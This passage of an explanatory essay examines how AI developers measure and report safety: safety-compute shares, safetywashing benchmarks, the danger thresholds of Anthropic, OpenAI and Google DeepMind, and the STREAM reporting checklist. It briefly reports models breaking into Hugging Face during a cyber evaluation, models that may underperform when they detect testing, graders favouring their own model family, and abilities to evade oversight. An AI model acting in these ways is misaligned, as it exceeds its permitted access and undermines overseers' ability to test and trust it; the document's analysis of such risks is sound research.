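| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Training the product to refuse harmful requests | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Security | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Everything else | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 8 | 24 |

Alder can say that it devotes 24% of its research computing to safety under the broad definition, and a critic can say 8% under the narrow one, without either being wrong. Suppose that a competitor, Birch, spends 10% of its research computing on interpretability, 2% on tests for dangerous capabilities, and nothing on the other two activities because it licenses a refusal filter from another company. Birch reports 12% under either definition. It looks half as committed as Alder if each company picks its own definition, but 50% more committed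 if both use the narrow one.

### What an activity standard would have to settle

A standard would first need categories narrow enough that two accountants would put the same project in the same category. "Safety research" is too broad for that, while "tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon" is nearly narrow enough. Companies should also publish the amount in each category as well as the total. Readers can then decide for themselves whether to count Alder's 4 units for security, so the standard does not have to settle every argument about what safety means.

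Refusal training is the hardest item in Alder's budget to classify. It makes the model harder to misuse, but Alder would do much of it anyway, because customers do not want a chatbot that embarrasses them. A standard could count such dual-purpose work in full, count a fixed fraction of it, or put it on a separate line, which seems best. An auditor can't easily check whether safety was the main purpose, and Alder would have every reason to say it was, so that test would be less reliable even though it sounds fairer. A standard could also borrow from the EU taxonomy's no-significant-harm test and exclude safety work that feeds directly into dangerous abilities, such as hacking tests that the company reuses to train a model to hack better.

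The denominator changes the result as much as the categories do. If Alder uses another 150 units to serve its customers, the 24% of its research computing that goes to safety is 9.6% of all its computing. Research computing is probably the better denominator, because otherwise a company's safety share would fall every time its product became more popular. But the standard would then have to define research as well.

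Companies should also report on a fixed period of one full financial year. Developers test most heavily for dangerous capabilities just before a release, so a figure for that quarter would overstate the year's safety work. The report should give the resources the company actually used and list planned use separately. An auditor could sample computing jobs from the company's logs and check that each was labelled correctly. Staff time is harder to audit, since one engineer may work on refusals in the morning and on model speed in the afternoon.

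Even a perfectly audited share would measure effort rather than safety. It would fall if Alder found a way to do the same interpretability research with less compute. A compute share also gives more weight to work that uses many chips than to work that mostly needs people, which is a reason to report staff alongside it.

### What firms did when a definition was worth money

China's tax rules offer a precedent involving ordinary research spending. Under a national programme, qualifying companies pay corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25% if their research and development spending exceeds a set share of sales. From 2008 the threshold was 3%, 4% or 6%, depending on the size of the firm. A company just below the threshold could save a lot of tax by spending a little more on research, or by reporting other expenses as research.

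In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Chen, Liu and colleagues studied the programme using firms' tax records. They first found that many firms reported research spending just above their own threshold and unusually few reported spending just below it. Firms would have no reason to cluster at 3%, 4% or 6% without the tax cut. The clustering therefore shows that firms responded to the rule, but not whether they did more research.

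To find out, the researchers looked at administrative costs, the heading under which Chinese firms also record research. If a firm relabels an office expense as research, its other administrative costs should fall by the same amount. Relative to sales, these other costs dropped abruptly among firms just over the threshold. The researchers then fitted an economic model of how firms choose between real research, relabelling and paying the higher rate, and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending.

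The estimate depends on the model, though the drop in administrative costs is visible without it. The estimate also implies that roughly three-quarters of the reported spending was real, so the threshold did lead to more research. A rule that a third of AI research budgets must go to safety might similarly produce some new safety research and some relabeling. Alder, at 24% on the broad definition, would need to reclassify only 10 more units to pass, perhaps its work on making the model follow instructions more accurately. How much AI companies would relabel is a guess, because the Chinese firms stood to save tax, while a developer today mostly stands to gain reputation. But the Chinese firms were filing returns with a tax authority, and no AI developer has to file a breakdown of its safety spending in a standard form.

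### Counting publications

Outsiders can count published research instead of relying on company accounts. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues cited an estimate that 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory used software to identify safety articles in a very large collection of research papers. In *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), it estimated that they made up about 2% of AI research, or roughly 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022.

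In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Acharya reviewed papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 relevant to developing AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. The largest group was about improving how models learn from human feedback, which is also one of the main ways that companies make their products more useful. Anyone who classed that work as product development would count far fewer safety papers.

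Publication counts are hard to fake outright because anyone can read the papers, but they are a poor measure of effort. A company can split one project into three papers, and some safety research stays private because it would help attackers or competitors. The counts are more useful for comparing fields of research over time than for ranking companies.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A developer could cite results instead of inputs, such as a new model's higher score on a safety benchmark (a standard test). In their 2024 paper on safetywashing, Ren and colleagues asked how much of such a score reflects safety rather than general ability.

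They began by building a *capability score* for each model. They collected the models' results on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the results on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test dominated because of its units. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test results along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its value on that combination. Among the 26 chat models in the study, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation across all 12 tests. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

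Next they ran the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing scores where necessary so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety and capability scores, which compares how the two sets of scores rank the models. For n models, it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on a safety test. Two models' ranks differ by one each, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. On that test, the more capable of two models usually also scores as safer.

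They repeated the calculation with training compute in place of the capability score, for the 21 chat models whose training compute they could find or estimate. For comparison, they note that mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%, and that the capability tests in their study had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They call any correlation below 40% low.

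On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers for how well people would like them, the correlation with capability was 78.7%. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, it was 62.1%. The figures for training compute were almost the same. Developers and researchers had treated both as measures of alignment, but they track general ability about as closely as the ability tests track one another. Results for the other groups varied widely:

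| What the benchmarks test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Matching human preferences | High |
| Knowledge of ethical norms | High |
| Truthfulness on common misconceptions | High |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising stronger AI | High |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | High or low, depending on the formula |
| Social bias | Low |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Low |
| Flattering the user; harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | Low or negative |
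| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | Strongly negative |

The last row makes sense, because a model that knows more biology and chemistry also knows more that would help someone build a weapon. A developer that wanted to look good could train a bigger model and report its improvement on the tests in the first four rows as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also publish its correlation with capability, which would make this trick easier to spot.

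Work that makes a model more capable can also make it less dangerous. A model that understands instructions better, for example, will delete fewer files by mistake. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems have fewer random accidents, but add that such systems can do more harm if people misuse them. They argue that safety research should improve safety beyond what normal development would deliver. If a larger model will score higher on truthfulness anyway, a developer that reports the higher score has not shown that it did anything extra for safety.

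This answer is persuasive for benchmark scores but weaker for research projects. Someone had to invent training on human feedback before every developer adopted it, and a correlation across finished models can't separate the gains that came from scale from those that took deliberate effort. Results from base models, which have not had the training that turns them into chat assistants, do support the answer. The correlation on MT-Bench was still 64.2% among them, and some of the best base models beat many chat models. So a good part of the "alignment" score seems to come from general ability alone.

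A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as the authors say. A test that gave models random marks would have a correlation near zero. The models in the study are now old, and developers have since put more work into some of these properties, so the individual percentages may have changed.

### What the benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks against the methods engineers use to deal with risk. It defines AI safety broadly, as work on preventing or mitigating harms from AI systems, so its sample includes tests for bias and toxic language as well as dangerous misuse.

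Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed, 170 (81%) test only for known problems, with prompts fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new forms of known problems, and two search for problems that nobody had anticipated. A developer can therefore do well on most published benchmarks by fixing known problems. Only 72 of the benchmarks state which risks they cover, so a reader often can't tell what a good score leaves out.

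Scoring is also crude. In 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass/fail rate, so a rude joke and a usable poison recipe each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those include a principled reason for their levels.

Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting failure rates for how often people make each kind of request. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such a request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, had similar refusal rates for test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and those involving hate or toxic language (95.1%). Self-harm requests made up about 5 in 10,000 real queries and hateful ones about 14 in 10,000, so the adjusted failure rates are roughly 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate.

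The adjustment is useful for everyday harms, but on its own it would be misleading for catastrophic ones. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, so a model that always helped would still have a tiny adjusted rate. Yu and colleagues also want benchmarks to weight each failure by its severity, which for weapons matters far more than frequency.

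## The danger thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Benchmark scores matter most when a developer uses them to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each write their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but in September it still used the framework's cyber threshold to classify its new model, Astra.

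The table paraphrases the main thresholds. "High" and "Critical" are OpenAI's names for its two levels.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
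| Biology, upper level | Replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19 or worse | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering or synthesis without people | None |
| Cyber | None | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
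| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months | Has substantially accelerated AI progress. A higher level: could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

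The lists also differ in whether they cover persuasion. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for manipulating people's beliefs, while OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025 and handles it through other policies.

The lower biology thresholds are the most alike, but the companies measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives no year for its lower threshold, and for its upper one it suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model can therefore count as much more help under one baseline than under another.

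The companies may also need different amounts of evidence before they declare a threshold crossed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 above its lower biology threshold as a precaution, and that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached Google DeepMind's own threshold. A reader can't tell from these decisions whether Gemini 3 Pro was less dangerous than the other two models or Google DeepMind was less cautious than the other two companies.

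Companies can also disagree with their critics about what a crossed threshold requires. OpenAI and safety experts agreed that GPT-5.3-Codex was High for cyber, the first model to reach that level. The experts argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown.

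### What a model can do and what harm it adds

OpenAI's cyber thresholds are *capability-based*, meaning they depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's is *outcome-based*, meaning it depends on how much harm a model would add.

Suppose Birch's new model can break into reasonably well-defended company networks without human help, but criminal gangs can already buy stolen passwords to those networks cheaply. Their main difficulty is collecting ransoms without getting caught. The model would meet OpenAI's definition of High, but it might not meet Google DeepMind's threshold, because few additional attacks would succeed. The reverse could happen with a model that can't hack anything by itself but adds a lot of harm by making millions of fraudulent emails slightly more convincing.

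Added harm is closer to what the public cares about, but to estimate it, a company has to forecast how criminals and defenders will behave. A company that wants to stay below the threshold can make those forecasts optimistic. Testers can check a capability more directly by seeing whether the model can break into a practice network.

Two releases in April 2026 show why it matters whether a developer's policy has a threshold for cyber capabilities. Anterola and colleagues compare results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards for it. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview's stronger result triggered no requirements under it. Anthropic could still protect the model voluntarily, but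 there was no written cyber rule that others could hold it to.

### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues try to translate the companies' wording into amounts that outsiders can compare. For misuse, their unit is expected harm per year. They multiply the number of attempts by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI:

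added harm = (attempts × success probability × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 10,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 2%, the expected harm becomes $200 million, so the model adds $100 million a year. A full estimate repeats this for every kind of attack and adds up the results.

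The paper then applies a multiplier to the estimate that depends on how the company releases the model. The multiplier is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers, and 2 if the company publishes the model's weights, the files that anyone can then copy and strip of safeguards. It is about 0.5 to 0.6 for public access with safety filters, and close to zero for use inside the company. In the example, the model would add $200 million a year with published weights and roughly $55 million with filters. If only vetted customers get access, the multiplier ranges from 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who would rarely pass the checks, to 0.09 for government hackers, who can pose as legitimate businesses.

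### The cyber estimate

The paper bases its cyber estimate on an outside figure for global cybercrime of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this figure among ten kinds of attack and estimates how much a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it.

The estimate for takeovers of large company networks assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million of harm per success. It also assumes that AI adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60% of these succeed, because the model completed 6 of 10 simulated attacks. The added harm is therefore 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year.

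They compare this yearly total of $67.9 billion with the $1 billion in property damage at which California's SB 53 counts a single incident as catastrophic, though they acknowledge that a yearly total is not the same as a single incident. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the total below $1 billion.

The paper describes its parameters as illustrative guesses. The ten baseline figures were chosen to add up to $500 billion, and the release multipliers have no source. The paper's second method puts the success rate of network takeovers at 8.4% instead of 60%. The paper also assumes that defenders get no benefit from AI, although the same model could help them find and fix flaws.

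The calculation is also limited because it counts only the extra attempts. If the 50,000 existing attempts also succeeded 60% of the time, rather than the assumed 50%, network takeovers would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

The result also barely separates strong models from weak ones. The paper estimates $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5 and $49.9 billion for an earlier model that never completes the simulated attack. Most of each total comes from assumed increases in phishing, email fraud, simple malware and ransomware against small firms. If regulators adopted $1 billion as the limit for public access, all three models would far exceed it.

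Anterola and colleagues base their proposed minimum threshold on the simulated attack rather than the dollar figures. A model would cross the threshold when its completion rate is distinguishable from zero, because no model released before 2026 had completed the attack. Testers would have to use a fixed setup and let the model process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). Models get further with more tokens, so without a fixed number a company could keep its model below the threshold by stopping the test early.

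The statistical rule is meant to protect against one lucky attempt, but a single success is enough to meet it. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, and with the type of interval the paper names (Clopper–Pearson), one success always puts it there. The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one completion in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The paper requires testers to fix the number in advance, but a company that picks its own number can pick a small one. A common standard would have to set the number of attempts for everyone.

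The most capable models have also already passed this minimum. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical for cyber. The paper that proposes the minimum also suggests higher thresholds, in less detail, for models that discover flaws by themselves or break into well-defended targets.

### Why biology has no number yet

For biology, the paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies the probabilities of success at each stage. It concludes that there is too little evidence to estimate those probabilities. Researchers can check cyber estimates against records of real break-ins, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Biology also lacks a test comparable to the simulated network attack, one that covers the whole process, that several organisations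 have validated, and that current models have not already mastered.

The existing results are mixed. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. A trial by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with the internet alone and those made with the language models of the time. In Anthropic's trials, people using Claude Opus 4 wrote protocols that scored 1.82 times as high as those of people without it. The ratio rose to 1.97 with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2, but Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so chance could explain both the rise and the fall. A model may also perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

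Anterola and colleagues therefore only outline a future threshold. It might apply when a model doubles the estimated chance of a successful attack, provided that the improvement comes from the physical and hands-on stages. This condition fits poorly with their formula, which multiplies the probabilities of success at each stage. Doubling any one probability doubles the total, even if the difficult stages keep that total small. So better planning counts as much as better laboratory work, unless planning was already almost certain to succeed.

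### A speed limit for automated AI research

Automated AI research has no single path to harm, so the paper measures the pace of progress and looks for a threshold implied by the companies' wording. Anthropic's threshold includes double the normal pace for a year, which gives 24 months of progress in 12, or 12 extra months. OpenAI's is five times the pace of 2024 for "several months". If that means three months, it gives 15 months of progress in 3, which is also 12 extra. Google DeepMind gives no figure. The paper therefore proposes a common threshold of five times the normal pace for at least three months.

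Progress is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 16.4 a year. They gained another 16 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, or about 43.6 a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier pace, so Mythos Preview does not cross the threshold. The scores are approximate, and Anthropic calculated the recent ones with its own selection of benchmarks.

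The two companies' thresholds match only in the cases chosen for the comparison. A developer that moved at four times the normal pace for a whole year would gain 36 extra months of progress, three times what Anthropic's threshold requires, but would never cross the common threshold. A limit on accumulated extra progress would avoid this problem. By that measure, Anthropic gained about seven extra months of progress in the four and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

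A company could also make its progress look slower by delaying a release. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview two months later, the same 16 points would have counted as 1.8 times the normal pace instead of 2.7. The paper suggests outside audits to address this. It also acknowledges that more chips could speed up progress without any automation, but argues that faster progress would call for more safety measures whatever the cause.

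### Would a common number be falsely precise?

A published figure of $67.9 billion would look more precise than it is. Changing only the starting estimate of global cybercrime, within its own confidence interval, gives results anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, and varying the other guesses would widen the range further. A company could exploit this without saying anything plainly false. In the earlier example, if it estimated that AI raised the success rate to 1.1% instead of 2%, the added harm would fall from $100 million to $10 million, and nobody would have the data to prove it wrong.

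The formula can still show where two companies disagree. If Alder estimates $10 million and Birch $100 million, readers can see whether the difference comes from attempts, success rates or release conditions, and can ask for evidence on that point. A test that outsiders can rerun, such as the simulated network attack, is a better basis for a shared threshold. It measures something narrower than total harm, but two laboratories that follow the same instructions should get similar results.

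OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes a different common measure, with shared thresholds based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI published, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model can hack a network or help with a weapon.

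### How the thresholds have moved

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic has changed its policy the most, and its changelog makes the changes unusually easy to follow.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy listed cyber as an area of concern, stating that advanced hacking ability could pose serious risks but that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped the category without settling the question, and version 3.4 still has no cyber threshold. Anthropic never had a finished cyber threshold, but it removed its public acknowledgement that it still had to set one.

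The same rewrite withdrew a larger promise, that Anthropic would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, it says, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. This gives outsiders much less assurance than a promise, because Anthropic would not be breaking any commitment if it chose not to pause.

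In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that, on a literal reading, "many models already" gave the kind of help its upper biology threshold described, but that this reading poorly matched the danger it had in mind. In May it changed the threshold from significant help to replacing scarce experts, in order to "better track the threat model of concern". That change makes the threshold harder for a model to meet, but the new wording also covers weapons comparable to COVID-19, while the old one required damage far beyond that. The change may therefore well have been a sincere correction, although Anthropic made it after saying that models met the old wording read literally, and a company that wanted to avoid a threshold would do the same.

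The July revision narrowed the threshold for automated research. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. If AI is doing most of the work but overall progress stays steady, the model does not cross the threshold. Anthropic says it wants to detect progress that speeds up further progress, and that a steady trend suggests this has not begun. Anthropic's promises to delay a model under certain conditions apply only above this threshold, as does its automatic duty to get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, so narrowing the threshold can postpone these safeguards.

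Anthropic had made some more practical changes in 2024. It stopped specifying its tests in advance because, it said, tests changed too quickly and a fixed set could miss new dangers. It also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. Anthropic argued that rushing made the tests worse, which is reasonable, but a dangerous model can now go unexamined for longer.

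Google DeepMind's latest revision was mostly stricter. It added "tracked" levels for abilities that could cause significant but not yet severe harm, including one for models that can evade basic oversight. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, reports that the company also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework removed the Low and Medium danger levels, leaving two of the original four. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, found its structure more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards rarely specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. A company can therefore honestly classify a model as High and still satisfy the framework with weak safeguards.

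OpenAI began its next rewrite after its models broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, reportedly having worked independently for days. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, says that a model now needs a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release. This corrects a weakness of thresholds that matter mainly at release, since the break-in happened during testing.

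### Clauses about competitors

All three companies make some of their obligations depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

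Google DeepMind takes rivals' models into account when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models are already public with few safeguards. It can also accept weaker security against model theft than it recommends, if that security matches what others apply to similar models. The company says some protections have little value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

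Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk. In the first case, the delay can end once Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead. Anthropic does not promise a delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, the case that worries its critics most.

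The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for a single company, but it can leave two companies without much reason to add safeguards that would work if both adopted them. Suppose Birch has already released an unprotected model that adds $100 million of harm a year. If Alder releases an equally capable one, it may add only $5 million, because most criminals already use Birch's. Alder can truthfully say that strong safeguards on its own model would prevent little harm. Once Alder's model is out, Birch can say the same about its own. Yet strong safeguards on both models would prevent most of the $105 million.

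OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this decline, but a company can be slightly more protective than a careless rival and still be careless. The clauses also depend on information about rivals that companies often lack. Anyone can test how easily a released model can be jailbroken, but few outsiders can inspect its developer's internal security. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

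### What twelve policies have in common

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compared the published policies of twelve developers in December 2025. Besides the three companies above, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Anterola and colleagues summarise its counts:

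| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Ways of holding the company accountable | 12 of 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 |
| Rules on how often to test | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |

The overlap is large for documents that companies mostly wrote voluntarily, and a common standard could start from the shared headings. But counting headings does not distinguish firm promises from vague intentions, and METR stresses that each policy is unique. The counts can also go out of date quickly. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and two months later Anthropic withdrew its unconditional commitment to stop when safeguards were inadequate.

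## Reporting dangerous-capability tests: the STREAM standard

A claim that a model is below a capability threshold depends on tests that most readers know only from a few paragraphs in the model report. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (August 2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a checklist of 28 criteria for what those paragraphs should contain. STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". They started from gaps they had noticed in recent model reports and revised the draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

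The first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. It would apply to Alder's virology exam, from the start of the report, but not to Birch's trial with forty biology students. It leaves out uplift studies like Birch's because they raise further problems, such as finding participants who resemble the people who might misuse the model.

### What the checklist asks for

The table gives one criterion from each of the six groups, applied to Alder's exam.

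| Group | Criteria | Something Alder would have to report |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | What score would show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and whether Alder chose that score before the test |
| Construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Which AI model marked the answers, if people did not |
| Elicitation (how testers draw out a model's full ability) | 3 | Which safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried to get around them |
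| Model performance | 3 | The margin of error and the number of times Alder ran the exam |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How many human experts took the exam, and their qualifications |
| Interpretation | 5 | How long the safety team had to consider the results before release |

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all of them. For example, a company either compares its model with people or explains why it did not.

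McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the first row with an invented multiple-choice exam on which people with an undergraduate science degree score 60%. The company says in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that its model can't give expert laboratory advice, while a higher score would only be a reason for more tests. This makes sense because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work, so a model that fails the exam would probably fail in the laboratory too, but one that passes might still be of little use there.

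It matters who grades the answers because researchers have found that AI models can recognise answers from their own model family and mark them more generously. The time allowed for interpreting the results also matters, since some companies have given their safety teams only hours or days to do this before a release.

### Full credit, partial credit and bad tests

Each criterion has minimum requirements and further requirements for full credit. A report gets half a point if it meets all the minimum requirements, and a full point if it also meets all or most of the others. For the margin of error, the minimum is a measure such as a 95% confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of runs. A company that says it ran the exam ten times but gives no such measure gets no points for that criterion.

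Graders score each test in a model report separately, except for the criteria on interpretation, which they can apply once to the whole report. They count only what the report contains, so the company has to include the scores of human experts even if the test's designers have already published them.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, and a poor test can be reported well. Suppose Alder asks its model ten easy questions and has another model mark the answers, without checking the marks. Alder can get full credit for the criterion on checking the grader by admitting that it did no check and briefly explaining why. That is reasonable for a reporting standard, since readers then know about the weakness, but a high total score would not mean that the test was good.

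A high total also does not mean that the model is safe, because a company could report clearly that its model is dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use STREAM to judge safety. If companies advertised their models as "STREAM-compliant", they would be misusing a disclosure rule in the same way as the fund managers who sold "Article 8" as a grade.

### Vouching for what a company can't print

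Some of the details would help an attacker. A company can often black out the dangerous parts of a sample question, such as the name of a pathogen, and still show how hard the task is. When it has to leave out more, such as its best methods for getting around safeguards, it can show the missing details to an independent body like a government AI security institute. The company loses no credit if its report includes a statement from that body vouching for those details, but its own claim to have shared them is not enough.

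STREAM gives little detail on what the statement must cover. The published practices of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release, suggest what a useful one would include. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and it discloses which versions it received. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from its reports but not unfavourable results. If it removes anything, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions, which readers couldn't otherwise tell.

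### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have written them to fit the checklist.

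For most tests, two of the three authors scored the report independently and wrote down their reasons, but only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment. All three had helped write STREAM, and they found that the scoring still required some subjective judgement.

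If each pair of alternatives counts once, the 28 criteria come to 23, which is the total the comparison uses. At least one report met 16 of the 23 at least partly for at least one test, and eight of those 16 fully. No report met the other seven. These totals combine the best parts of all three reports, and individual tests did worse:

| Report | Test | Applicable criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
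| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The industry as a whole would probably have scored lower, because Reed and colleagues picked reports that were unusually detailed for the time. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or one with too little detail on these tests to compare.

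Many of the gaps would be easy to close. For instance, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals.

The seven criteria that nobody met include a sample question, full details of how the testers prompted the model, and a statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps to make them usable. Readers can't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan an attack, but one partly redacted question would have shown them. Publishing one question out of 33 carries little risk of helping attackers or of ending up in the training data of later models, though companies may worry about both.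 OpenAI had already published a redacted example in 2024.

### Evidence from 2026

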